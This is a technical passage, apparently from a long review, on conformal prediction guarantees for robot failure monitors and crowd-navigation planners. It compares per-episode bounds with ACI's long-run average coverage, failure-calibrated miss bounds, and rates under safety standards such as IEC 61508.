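2. Run ACI along each calibration path, starting from the same settings every time. This gives a band that widens after errors and narrows after correct predictions.
3. For each calibration path, find the largest distance by which the path leaves its ACI band. If it never leaves, the distance is zero.
4. Take the k-th smallest of these distances, with the usual corrected k, and widen the ACI band of a new path by that amount at every step.

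The widened band covers the whole new path with probability at least 1 − α. The proof is the same as for peak scores, and it applies because ACI restarts from scratch on every path, so exchangeable paths yield exchangeable distances.

A robot monitor could use the same construction. The engineer would run ACI on the scores from each successful calibration episode, record the largest amount by which a score exceeds ACI's threshold, and add the corrected quantile of those amounts to ACI's threshold in new episodes. The chance of any false alarm in a new successful episode would be at most α.

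The adaptation could hide slow failures, though. With direct updates, η = 0.02 and a step-level target of 0.05, ACI's threshold rises by 0.019 after each step with a score above it. If a failure raises the score by only 0.015 per step, the threshold keeps up, and the score never exceeds it by enough to trigger an alarm unless the added margin is tiny. When the robot in the first section dropped the square, the score climbed by about 0.08 per step, which would be too fast for the threshold to keep up.

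Zhou and colleagues tested CAFHT on simulated random paths of 100 steps and on 1,291 simulated pedestrians over 20 steps. Among the random paths, 10% were hard ones, with ten times the noise variance of the others. They compared CAFHT with a method that has fixed normalizing constants and with a Bonferroni correction. All three methods covered the whole path about 90% of the time, as intended. CAFHT had the narrowest bands on average and covered more of the hard paths than the method with fixed constants. The Bonferroni bands were too wide to be informative.

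CAFHT needs extra calibration data to choose ACI's step size. It picks the step size that gives the best-looking bands on half of the calibration paths and sets the margin on the other half, because using the same paths for both would break exchangeability. With α = 0.05, a robot monitor would then need at least 38 successful calibration episodes rather than 19.

Zhou and colleagues also state that CAFHT keeps ACI's long-run average guarantee along each path, with an error rate that converges to the target. But widening a band can only remove errors, so the guarantee becomes an upper limit, and the long-run error rate may be below the target. The guarantee also holds only as the path grows without limit, so it is of little use for a robot episode of 200 steps. CAFHT therefore protects against a change between episodes, such as new lighting, no better than a fixed threshold does. The team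 lists relaxing exchangeability as future work.

### Coverage across series and along one series

*Conformal Prediction with Temporal Quantile Adjustments* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of coverage for a collection of time series, such as blood tests from many patients. Cross-sectional coverage means that at any fixed time, the prediction interval contains the true value for at least a share 1 − α of randomly drawn series. Longitudinal coverage means that along almost every series, after some initial period, each new value falls inside its interval with probability at least 1 − α, given the past of that series. Even with 90% cross-sectional coverage, one patient in ten could have intervals that are wrong every time.

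Neither cross-sectional nor longitudinal coverage limits the chance that a series contains at least one error. For a robot, a separate threshold for each step provides cross-sectional coverage but does not control the episode false-alarm rate. Longitudinal coverage at 95% still allows ten errors in a typical 200-step episode.

The paper's method, TQA, adjusts the quantile for each series as it unfolds. One version, TQA-B, ranks the series by their recent forecast errors and uses wider intervals for those with large errors and narrower ones for the rest, while keeping the average miscoverage level across series at α. Even if recent errors are misleading, cross-sectional coverage can't fall by more than about 1.2 percentage points when α = 0.1 and there are 100 calibration series.

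The other version, TQA-E, applies an ACI-style update along each series. Its long-run error rate is at most α on every series, but the authors note that it achieves this with infinitely wide intervals. They believe a meaningful longitudinal guarantee cannot be achieved without strong assumptions about the data.

They tested both versions on hospital, insurance, COVID-19, brain-signal and electricity data with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 89–90% of values on average, but only 58–69% in the least-covered tenth of series. TQA-B raised that figure to 69–75% and TQA-E to 79–82%. Part of the shortfall is due to chance, because the team measured coverage over only 20 time steps. Even if each interval independently had a 10% chance of missing, the least-covered tenth would average about 77%. TQA-E exceeded 77% partly because some of its intervals were infinite.

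A later paper, *Conformal Predictions for Longitudinal Data* (2023), proves both kinds of coverage for its method, but only in the limit of long series.

### Online robot monitors that average over time steps

Some robot monitors adapt during operation, but they count errors per time step rather than per episode. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) predicts collisions of simulated cars. At each step, a network forecasts the car's path over the next five steps and computes a safety margin, which is the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle minus a required distance. The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted margin is smaller than an allowance C. An error is a forecast that overstates the true margin by more than C, and ACI adjusts C to keep the average error rate near 10%.

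The true margin is available five steps later, so the monitor doesn't have to wait for the episode to end. It can still measure the forecast's error after an alarm, but the true margin will reflect any braking by the car. When forecasts get worse, ACI increases C, which causes more alarms. To limit this, the team retrains the forecaster on situations where its errors were large.

Their guarantee concerns missed dangers and puts no bound on false alarms, per step or per episode. One theorem shows that in a run where the monitor never raises an alarm, the average probability of safety is at least 90%, minus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. The proof treats the absence of alarms as certain. If alarms sometimes occur, the same argument shows only that, in the long run, on average at most 10% of all steps are both unsafe and without an alarm. If a collision is coming at only 5% of steps,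 a monitor could miss every one and stay within that limit.

In tests, the full monitor caught a larger share of violations than the alternatives in nearly all conditions. One alternative was robust conformal prediction, which limits the probability of error at each step, but only for distribution shifts up to a chosen size. The team calls that guarantee "slightly stronger" than ACI's, but it doesn't limit the chance of at least one error during an episode.

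*AdaptNC* (Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) adapts both the threshold and the shape of the predicted region. If strong wind pushes a drone to one side, for instance, its forecast errors mostly point in that direction, and a region with a fixed shape has to grow on all sides to contain them. AdaptNC periodically fits a new convex region to recent errors, weighted by how fast conditions seem to be changing, and uses DtACI to adjust the threshold at every step. In tests where other robots changed their behavior, the environment changed or sensors degraded, it kept coverage near the target with smaller regions than methods that adapt only the threshold.

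A new shape puts the scores on a different scale, so the old threshold may suddenly be far too high or too low. Tumu and colleagues call this "coverage shock". Their remedy is to recompute the most recent scores with the new shape and rerun the threshold updates on them. Each such replay makes the working level jump by some amount J that real errors didn't cause. For a single copy of ACI, the average error rate then satisfies

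(1/T) Σ errₜ − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1} + Σ J) / (γT).

The average still approaches α if the sum of the jumps grows more slowly than T, which is essentially the condition in their analysis. They aim for this average only in settings where the distribution shift fades over time, and they make no claim about whole episodes. SFF also changes its score, and does so after every episode, but it never resets its threshold. Its formula therefore has no jump term, but the threshold can be on the wrong scale for a while after the score changes.

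Adapting at every step can also fail outright. In *CoCoNav* (2026), a study of robots that move through crowds, ACI's uncertainty repeatedly became infinite after a distribution shift. The paper reports ACI's error only for the moments when its uncertainty was finite, and notes that this understates the true error.

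## What does average coverage mean for a robot that plans its path with it?

A robot that moves among people can use a conformal threshold to plan its path rather than to raise alarms. It predicts where each pedestrian will be at the next few steps, draws a circle around each predicted position and chooses a path that stays clear of the circles. The score is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, and the threshold is the circle's radius. A miss means a pedestrian was outside their circle, so the robot may have planned to drive where someone is walking.

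Both main constructions use model predictive control, in which the robot plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first and then plans again.

### A bound for the whole route

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, want the robot to keep its distance at every step of a route. For a route of T steps, they prove that

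P(c(xₜ, Yₜ) ≥ 0 for all t from 1 to T) ≥ 1 − α,

where xₜ is the robot's state, Yₜ holds the pedestrians' positions, and c is the distance to the nearest pedestrian minus a required safety distance.

They start from complete pedestrian trajectories collected in advance. For each step of the route, they compute the prediction error in every calibration trajectory and use the corrected quantile at level α/T, instead of α, as the radius. The pedestrian is then outside any given circle with probability at most α/T, so by the Bonferroni correction mentioned earlier, the chance of this happening at any step of the route is at most α. The planner must keep the robot at least the safety distance plus the radius away from each predicted position, so the robot is at least the safety distance from the pedestrian whenever the pedestrian is inside the circle. Only the circles for the next step matter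 in the proof, because the robot replans before it reaches the later ones.

The theorem assumes that new pedestrian trajectories come from the same distribution as the calibration trajectories, that the robot's movements do not change how people walk, and that the planner finds a feasible path at every step. The second assumption is doubtful, since people step aside for robots, but Lindemann and colleagues consider it approximately true for a car that drives conservatively.

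Dividing α by T also requires a lot of data. With α = 0.05, a 20-step route needs at least 399 calibration trajectories and a 200-step route needs 3,999. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that works like the peak score. It uses a quantile of the largest errors from each trajectory as a single radius, which takes only 19 trajectories. A planner that uses neither method has no guarantee for the whole route. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), for example, calibrates each step at level α and notes that its guarantee holds only per step.

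In their first experiment, Lindemann and colleagues simulated three pedestrians over 20 steps of an eighth of a second each, with 2,000 calibration trajectories and a target of 95% (α = 0.05). Of 500 new trajectories, 498 (99.6%) stayed inside every circle predicted at the start, so the circles were larger than necessary.

In the second experiment, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA. It came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 runs. If the true rate were 5%, a result at least this good would occur only 3.7% of the time. However, the theorem doesn't strictly cover this test. The route had 60 steps, but the team divided α by 30, which by the same argument allows a 10% chance of a miss. They also used the smallest radius found at any time for each prediction length, and let the planner relax the distance constraint when it had no other solution.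 They had enough calibration trajectories (1,500) to divide α by 60 if they had used the largest recorded error as each radius.

### An average over the steps

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that needs no calibration trajectories. The robot learns the radii from its recent prediction errors as it moves. It can check a prediction made five steps ahead only five steps later, so the method keeps a separate ACI level for each prediction length and updates each level with the latest prediction of that length that it can check.

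The team set out to make the probability of safety at least 1 − α at each time. What they prove is a statement about the average:

(1/T) Σ P(c(xₜ, Yₜ) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − α − (α₁ + γ)/(γT).

This is the ACI bound, rewritten in terms of probabilities. It allows pedestrians to change their behavior at any time, including in response to the robot. It also assumes that the planner always finds a feasible path, which conflicts with the ACI proof because the proof sometimes needs a circle of infinite radius, which no path can avoid. Dixit and colleagues therefore cap the radius at the largest error that is physically possible in one step. The proof still holds if errors can't exceed this cap. In practice, they also reset negative levels to zero, which erases part of ACI's correction, so the exact bound no longer follows.

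The method was tested on a simulated drone that had to dodge a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 throws for each of two values of α.

| Method | Feasible plan, α = 0.025 | Frisbee avoided if feasible | Feasible plan, α = 0.05 | Frisbee avoided if feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive regions | 83.8% | 99.2% | 80.9% | 100% |
| Kalman filter with Gaussian errors | 97.1% | 100% | 97.6% | 100% |

The adaptive regions let the drone fly closer to the frisbee, with an average closest distance of 2.7–2.9 compared with 4.3–5.3 for the Kalman filter. But in 16–19% of throws the planner failed to find a feasible path, so the safety theorem didn't apply. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to sudden jumps in the regions' size when the step size is too large, and suggest adding a backup controller.

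### Ten misses at one crossing

Suppose a delivery robot drives a 200-step route at two steps a second, with a target of 5%, a starting level of 0.05 and γ = 0.005. A pedestrian waits at the curb, runs across the robot's path and then stands on the far side. The predictions are exact while the pedestrian stands still, but during the crossing each prediction error is larger than all earlier ones.

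| Steps | Pedestrian | Misses | ACI level at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–120 | waits at the curb | 0 | 0.08 |
| 121–130 | runs across | 10 | 0.0325 |
| 131–200 | stands on the far side | 0 | 0.05 |

The robot misses on 10 of 200 steps, exactly 5%, and the level ends where it began. But coverage is 100% while the pedestrian stands still and zero during the five seconds of the crossing. The long wait makes this worse by raising the level, which allows more misses in a row before the circle becomes infinite.

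The average guarantee allows errors to cluster on every route, just as it allows a false alarm in every episode. Here they cluster because people are hardest to predict when they start, stop or turn, which they often do at crossings.

For a single route, the guarantee is weaker still. ACI's bound allows 20 misses in the first 200 steps, or 10%. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) criticizes the adaptive approach because a robot would need a long warm-up among people before the average guarantee became useful. Its method simulates how people would respond to the robot's plan and calibrates on those responses, which helps only to the extent that real people behave like the simulated ones.

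### Misses, collisions and frozen robots

A miss doesn't always lead to a collision. The pedestrian may leave the circle on the side away from the robot, or by only a few centimeters when the safety distance is half a meter. The proofs treat every miss as a possible violation, so the true violation rate is usually lower than the miss rate. The difference is smallest at a crossing, where an efficient planner routes the robot along the edge of the circle.

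Replanning also limits the harm from poor coverage. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, simulated a vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, whose behavior they changed after calibration. Outdated circles often led to safety violations when the vehicle planned once and followed that plan to the end. Replanning at every step reduced collisions, even where coverage was poor. Collisions occurred only when an obstacle was far outside its circle. Replanning works if the robot can still brake or swerve after it sees the error, so its value depends on speed and distance, which coverage does not measure.

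The stronger guarantee may require regions too large to be useful. Suppose prediction errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ in each of two directions. A circle with a 5% chance of a miss has a radius of 2.45σ. To limit the chance of any miss over 200 steps to 5%, the Bonferroni correction requires a radius of 4.07σ, which makes the circle's area 2.8 times as large. In a crowd, such circles can block every path and make the robot stop, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. In the CARLA test, a plan for the whole route made at the start was infeasible because predictions far ahead need very large circles. Replanning along the way avoids most of this problem. In the smaller simulation, it reduced the average cost, a measure of how fast and how far the robot drove, from 414 to 367.

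Changing the shape of the regions can make them smaller while raising coverage. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) replaces circles with ellipses, which can be longer in the direction where predictions are worst. The average area fell from 0.885 to 0.352 square meters. Coverage of positions one step ahead rose from 76.7% to 81.4% when people crossed the robot's path and from 82.9% to 87.1% when they merged into it. Coverage was still below the 90% target in both cases, partly because the planner clips the regions to keep the robot moving. This clipping also removes the formal guarantee.

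### Limiting the average loss instead

A robot that calibrates its circles reacts to every prediction error, including errors about a pedestrian 30 meters away. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, drop the circles and adjust the robot's caution directly. A number λ sets how aggressively the robot behaves. After each step, the robot incurs a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1, and the rule sets

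λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ),

where ε is the highest acceptable average loss. A loss above ε makes the robot more cautious. If ℓₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this is the ACI update.

The proof also resembles ACI's, but ACI can always fall back on an infinite region, and a robot has no action that is guaranteed to be safe. Lekeufack and colleagues therefore assume that the decisions are "eventually safe". This means that there is a level λ_safe such that if λ stays at or below it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε, whatever the pedestrians do. K can be larger than 1 because a robot needs time to brake or turn. Under this assumption, λ can't fall below λ_safe − Kη, and adding up the updates gives

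(1/T) Σ ℓₜ ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/T.

The robot can now ignore prediction errors that don't affect its decisions. But the bound still applies to an average, and its usefulness depends on the loss. In the navigation test, the robot had to cross a busy area in one recorded video of pedestrians. The loss was the negative distance to the nearest person, with a target of two meters, so the bound applied to the average distance.

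| Planner | Time to goal | Closest distance | Average distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.1 m | yes |
| ACI regions, step size 0.01 | 26.7 s | 0.80 m | 4.6 m | yes |
| Adjusts λ, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.3 m | yes |
| Adjusts λ, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | 3.6 m | no |
| Fixed high caution | never arrives | 2.27 m | 6.3 m | no |

Every planner in the table met the two-meter average, even the one that ignored people, because long stretches far from anyone made up for the close encounters. Adjusting λ was faster than using ACI regions at every step size tested and avoided collisions at three of the four, but the test used a single video. The ACI planner's regions were sometimes so large that it stood still, and pedestrians then walked into it. Standing still was therefore not safe, which is also a problem for the assumption of eventual safety.

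An average is more suitable when later successes can make up for earlier failures, as they reasonably can when a factory robot drops an item. In a second test, a simulated robot picked items from a conveyor belt, and the rule adjusted the belt's speed to keep failed grasps at or below 5%. It met this target and picked about as many items as a method that knew the best speed for the target in advance.

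For navigation, an engineer could let each t stand for a whole route and set the loss to 1 if the route contains a collision. The theorem then limits the long-run share of routes with a collision, if some setting of λ is safe enough. Lekeufack and colleagues also give an offline version for exchangeable cases, which bounds the expected loss in the next case by ε. With the collision loss, ε bounds the probability of a collision on the next route. The offline version requires that more caution never increases the loss, and the engineer has to work out what would have happened on each calibration route under other values of λ, usually in a simulator.

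### Stronger bounds and their assumptions

Several planners from 2026 still rely on average coverage. *CoCoNav*, tested on a four-legged robot, regulates long-run coverage separately for each prediction length. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a robot that hands control to a backup policy when its estimated safety margin gets too small. The guarantee limits the long-run share of errors, which the paper relates to the whole deployment. Early tasks in effect calibrate the filter for later ones, so the guarantee offers little protection to people near the robot during those early tasks.

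*CoSMO* (2026), a method for robots that map the objects around them, proves that if the region at step t fails with probability at most α′ₜ, then the probability that the robot comes too close to an object at that step is also at most α′ₜ. But this theorem assumes the bound α′ₜ on the region's failure probability, and the corollary that removes the assumption again gives only a long-run average guarantee.

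Rahaman and colleagues do prove a bound for the whole route after conditions change. They assume the robot can observe a quantity that describes the change, such as traffic density. A generative model produces synthetic prediction errors for the current value of that quantity, and the planner calibrates on the largest scaled error over all steps and obstacles. An extra margin covers the difference between synthetic and real errors. The guarantee holds if that difference is no larger than an assumed limit r and the planner always finds a feasible path.

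In their simulation, the versions with the extra margin kept coverage at the 90% target and avoided nearly all collisions in ten changed environments, five of which the generative model had not seen in training. Synthetic data without the margin still led to some violations. The weak point is r, which nobody can know without data from the new conditions, so Rahaman and colleagues estimate it for unfamiliar conditions from the most similar familiar ones. They leave obstacles that react to the robot for future work.

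Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address such reactions. Their robot follows one plan for a whole batch of routes, measures how far pedestrians strayed from their predicted paths, and then updates the plan. Because a new plan may change how pedestrians walk, the next radius has to satisfy

r_new ≥ q + β · (size of the change in plan),

where q is the radius calibrated under the old plan and β limits how strongly a change in the robot's actions can alter a pedestrian's path. With high probability over the calibration data, each route under the new plan is then safe with probability at least 1 − α. The method needs a known limit β, a starting radius that is already safe, and many routes per plan. With α = 0.1 and 95% confidence in the calibration, it needs at least 150 routes for each update. With the 1,000 that the team used in its car simulation, the calibration has to aim for 6.1% misses to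 guarantee 10%.

In that simulation, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78 while coverage stayed at the target. When the team recalibrated without the allowance for changed behavior, coverage dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the plan stopped changing. In a second simulation, with five other drones, the radius fell from 8 meters to about 1 meter. There were no collisions, but the simpler methods had none either, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The team calibrated a radius for each of the five drones and used the largest. That covers each drone with 90% probability, but by the same argument, the probability of covering all five at once is only guaranteed to be at least 50%.

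## Which guarantee does a safety claim need?

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts at a task and 100 of them fail. Its monitor has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 60%. An alarm doesn't stop the robot, so the operator sees every outcome.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Failures | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Both guarantees concern the 45 false alarms, and neither limits the 40 missed failures. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy the per-episode bound and miss all 100 failures. Jadhav and colleagues state that their long-run bound has the same limitation. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, nobody can guarantee detection without calibrating on failures or making assumptions about the unfamiliar conditions in which failures occur.

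### Calibrating on failures

The rank argument works for failures too. Suppose the engineer records the peak scores of m failing episodes. For a tolerated miss rate ε, let

j = ⌊ε(m + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down, and let the monitor raise an alarm when the score reaches the j-th smallest of those peaks. If a new failure is exchangeable with the recorded ones, its peak is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks. The monitor misses it only if its peak is below the j-th smallest, so

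P(no alarm | the episode fails) ≤ j/(m + 1) ≤ ε.

The rule requires j to be at least 1, which takes at least 19 failures when ε = 0.05. A 5% false-alarm bound requires the same number of successes, but failures usually take longer to collect. If one attempt in ten fails, collecting 19 failures takes about 190 attempts.

The two bounds can require different thresholds. In the peg task, the highest peak among the 19 successes was 0.79. Suppose the lowest peak among 19 failures is 0.61. A threshold of 0.79 limits false alarms to 5%, and a threshold of 0.61 limits misses to 5%. But five of the 19 successes peaked above 0.61, which suggests a false-alarm rate of about 26% at the lower threshold. With these data, no single threshold gives both guarantees at 5%. The engineer needs either a better score or both thresholds, for instance slowing the robot at 0.61 and stopping it at 0.79.

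Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) use this approach for warnings in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. In their driving example, a model forecasts how nearby cars will move, and the safety score is the predicted distance to the nearest car. The system warns the driver unless this distance is large compared with those it predicted in recorded situations that turned out to be unsafe. For a miss rate of at most ε, the method needs more than 1/ε − 1 unsafe examples. Luo and colleagues recommend about 1.5/ε − 1, or 29 for a 5% miss rate.

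With fewer examples, the false-alarm rate has to rise. Given m examples, any warning rule that uses only the ranking of scores and guarantees a miss rate of ε for every distribution must provably give false alarms in at least 1 − (m + 1)ε of safe situations. With nine examples and ε = 0.05, the minimum is half of safe situations, even if the score separates safe from unsafe perfectly.

They tested the method on two datasets of recorded drives, with roughly 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration. Averaged over 100 random splits, the miss rate stayed within the bound. On one dataset, nuScenes, the false-alarm rate was generally well below 1%. They also tested the method on predicting whether a robot's grasp would fail. A target miss rate of 5% led to 5% misses and 11% false alarms, and a target of 10% led to 10% misses and 4% false alarms. When they replaced the grasp score with random numbers,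 the miss rate still met its bound, but the false-alarm rate rose to 90–95%.

The method uses only the unsafe examples, so failures can be more common in calibration than in deployment. An engineer can therefore deliberately collect failures, as long as their kinds and proportions match those in deployment. For example, a monitor calibrated only on dropped squares has no guarantee for jammed ones.

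The guarantee applies to each unsafe situation separately, and the misses may be correlated. Luo and colleagues argue that correlation matters little to individual drivers, who will rarely face more than one collision, but could matter to a company with a large fleet. They report that the miss rate varied little between splits, and take this as evidence against clustering. However, at a 4% target the variance was 0.0019, a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the target. Chance alone would produce about this much variation with around 50 unsafe examples for calibration and a similar number for testing. The test also couldn't have revealed misses that cluster within one drive, because the team took only one trajectory from each recorded scene.

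### Alarms that come in time

A robot monitor needs a bound that covers a whole episode, because it computes many scores in each one. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) proves such a bound. A person watches a robot, possibly in simulation, and stops each run when it becomes unsafe. The monitor stores the state in which each unsafe run ended. During later runs, it raises an alarm whenever the current state is within a cutoff distance of a stored one. The method sets this cutoff using the distances between stored states, so it needs no separate calibration set, which helps when failures are scarce.

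The proof needs only the last state of an unsafe run. That state is exchangeable with the stored ones, so it triggers an alarm with probability at least 1 − ε. The chance of an alarm at some point in the run is at least as high, however the earlier states depend on each other. If a share β of all runs becomes unsafe, then

P(a run becomes unsafe without an alarm) ≤ εβ.

For example, an engineer might want at most 1% of runs to fail without an alarm. If 10% of runs fail, the monitor can miss up to 10% of failures (ε = 10%), and calibrating it to that level requires only nine recorded failures. If the failure rate later doubles, the bound on runs that fail without an alarm doubles to 2%.

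In one simulation, a quadcopter's controller had no information about four obstacles, and the quadcopter crashed in 52% of its demonstration flights. Feldman and colleagues calibrated a monitor on 25 of the crashes with ε = 0.2. In 50 test flights, the quadcopter never crashed without an alarm, while the bound allows about five such crashes on average. They repeated the whole procedure 20 times with 500 test flights each, and the share of flights that crashed without an alarm stayed within εβ.

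An alarm at the moment of the crash would satisfy this theorem but would be useless. Feldman and colleagues therefore suggest that the person stop the run early or mark a state several steps before the failure. *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents* (Katz, Braimah and colleagues, 2026) makes the lead time a setting. Its method adds warnings to an existing policy and provably keeps the rate of failures without a timely warning below a limit the user chooses. Like the other miss bounds, this one requires calibration and test episodes to be exchangeable.

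They also train the warning system to raise few false alarms. In small problems where they could compute the lowest possible false-alarm rate, the system came close to it. They also tested it on simulated humanoid walking and quadcopter flight. When they deliberately broke exchangeability, the rate of failures without a timely warning rose fairly gradually.

For other monitors, timely detection has been measured but is not guaranteed. *CheckVLA* (2026), a monitor for mobile robots on long tasks, flagged 70.4% of 186 natural failures in time, with an effective lead of 10.6 steps.

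Even a timely alarm prevents nothing if the response to it doesn't work. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), a paper about software agents, gives a rule for when intervening does more good than harm. Let r be the share of failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Intervening helps only if the failure rate is above

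p* = d/(r + d).

In the example with 1,000 attempts, suppose every needless alarm ruins the attempt, so d is 5%, and the response rescues half of the failures the monitor detects, so r is 30%. Then p* is 14.3%, above the 10% failure rate, and the monitor rescues 30 attempts but ruins 45. If the response rescued every detected failure, p* would be 7.7% and the monitor would be worth using. The paper recommends estimating these rates in a pilot study of 50 to 100 tasks. That is a small sample for estimating them, since 100 attempts would contain about ten failures and four or five false alarms.

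### What a claim has to specify

"The monitor has an error rate of 5%" could mean many things. To make the claim usable, the engineer has to specify which event counts as an error, the unit for counting it, the cases the rate is conditional on, the assumptions behind the rate, and whether it applies to the next case or to an average.

An error rate can change by a factor of ten depending on which attempts it is calculated over. In the table above, the monitor misses 40% of failures, but only 4% of all attempts are missed failures. An alarm occurs in 5% of successes, but 43% of alarms are false (45 of 105). An attempt that ends without an alarm has a 4.5% chance of having failed (40 of 895).

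A limit on the false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee that most alarms are correct, though *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* infers from its limit that any warning probably reflects unfamiliar conditions. If only 1% of attempts fail and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, 1,000 attempts produce about six correct alarms and 50 false ones, so roughly nine alarms in ten are false.

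A safety claim also needs to define its events precisely. An "alarm" might be any score above the threshold or only one that stops the robot, and a "detection" might or might not have a deadline. The claim should cover everything that can raise an alarm. The monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* combines a score for inconsistent actions with a vision-language model that judges progress, but its false-alarm proof covers only the score. If either can raise an alarm, the system as a whole has no proven limit on false alarms.

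A rate often looks very different in other units. If the robot makes ten-second attempts back to back, it makes 360 an hour. At the rates above, the monitor would raise about 16 false alarms and miss about 14 failures an hour.

A guarantee depends on the calibration conditions and the exact procedure. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, for example, computes a threshold on each of 32 random halves of its normal runs and averages the thresholds. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one split, but the rank argument applies to each threshold separately and doesn't automatically carry over to the average.

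For the peg task, a complete claim might read: "With the objects and lighting used in calibration, the next attempt that would succeed has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm, averaged over possible calibration sets." The table shows which guarantees some common claims need.

| Claim | Guarantee that fits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The next successful attempt has at most a 5% chance of a needless stop | Peak-score threshold or functional band | At least 19 successes, exchangeable with the next one |
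| About 5% of this month's successful attempts contain an alarm | ACI with one update per success | The true outcome of every attempt, including any that an alarm stopped |
| The next failing attempt has at most a 5% chance of going without a timely alarm | Threshold calibrated on failures | At least 19 failures, exchangeable with the next one, and a deadline for the alarm |
| At most 1% of attempts fail without an alarm | Miss bound multiplied by the failure rate | Also an upper limit on the failure rate |
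| Injuries occur less than once in a stated number of hours | None of these alone | Also the rates of attempts, failures and failed responses, and the chance of injury from each |

For operator workload, the long-run average can be the more useful guarantee. Suppose the robot succeeds 10,000 times in a month and the target false-alarm rate is 5%. ACI with a step size of 0.05 and one update per success keeps the number of false alarms between 479 and 521, even if conditions change. A fixed threshold calibrated on 19 successes has an expected total of 500, but even if conditions stay the same, about one calibration set in seven gives a threshold that causes more than 1,000 false alarms a month.

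However, the monthly total doesn't limit the number of false alarms in any particular shift. A shift with 100 successes could have up to 26 under the same rule. If one operator has to handle them all, the claim should also include a limit per shift, which would need separate evidence.

### Averages in safety standards

Safety standards use averages too. IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, sets separate targets for safety functions in low-demand operation and in high-demand or continuous operation. For low demand, where the function has to act at most once a year, the measure is the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand, which is comparable to a miss rate per failing episode. For high-demand or continuous operation, it is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. ISO 13849, a standard for machine control systems, also uses an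 hourly measure.

Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* describes a dangerous failure as one in which the system can't carry out its safety function correctly. An engineer calculates the hourly frequency of these failures by adding the values for all parts of the chain, so the monitor's value alone isn't enough. A reference page titled *IEC 61508:2010* gives a range of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for the lowest of the standard's four safety levels.

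Conformal calibration alone can hardly reach such rates. The robot in the example fails 36 times an hour. Suppose one failure in 1,000 could injure someone if the monitor missed it. Dangerous failures then occur 0.036 times an hour, and the monitor must miss fewer than 0.028% of them to keep dangerous misses under 10⁻⁵ an hour. A conformal bound at that level needs about 3,600 recorded dangerous failures. A robot that works near people therefore needs other protection, such as limits on its force and speed, and its safety case can't rest mainly on a learned monitor.

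The standard's usual calculations also leave out the monitor's most likely errors. iTeh Standards' *EN 61508-6:2010* describes these calculations as methods for estimating the probability of dangerous hardware failures, using tools such as fault trees. But a failing episode can get a low score because it looks like a success, even when every component is working as designed.

The measures count only dangerous failures, so they exclude needless stops as long as stopping is safe. Stopping is often safe for a factory arm, but a drone can't simply stop in midair, and a surgical robot may be holding tissue. *Functional safety and IEC 61508*, an introductory guide, explains that judging safety requires considering the whole system and its environment. If stopping is safe, both false-alarm guarantees mainly support claims about availability and workload. False alarms can still affect safety indirectly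 if they lead operators to ignore the monitor.

The averages in these standards differ from the one that ACI guarantees. A limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour is an expected frequency so low that most machines never have the failure. With ACI and a target such as 5%, errors occur regularly during operation.

A long-run average guarantee like ACI's is appropriate when only the total matters and no single error does serious harm. Time spent on resets qualifies, because an hour saved on Tuesday makes up for an hour lost on Monday. Injuries and the planning misses described earlier do not. The people who bear the errors should also be the ones who benefit when errors are later avoided. If a robot works in ten homes and all its false alarms occur in one, a good overall average does little for the family living there.

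### What a test can support

An engineer can check a claim by fixing the threshold and running new episodes. If n independent successes contain no alarm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When a test produces no false alarms, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate is the rate at which that result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. With 20 successful episodes the limit is 13.9%. With 59 it is 4.95%, and 59 is the smallest number that can support a claim that the rate is below 5%. If one episode raises a false alarm, the engineer needs 93 successful episodes in total to support the same claim.

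Unlike the conformal bound, such a test measures the one threshold that the robot will actually use.

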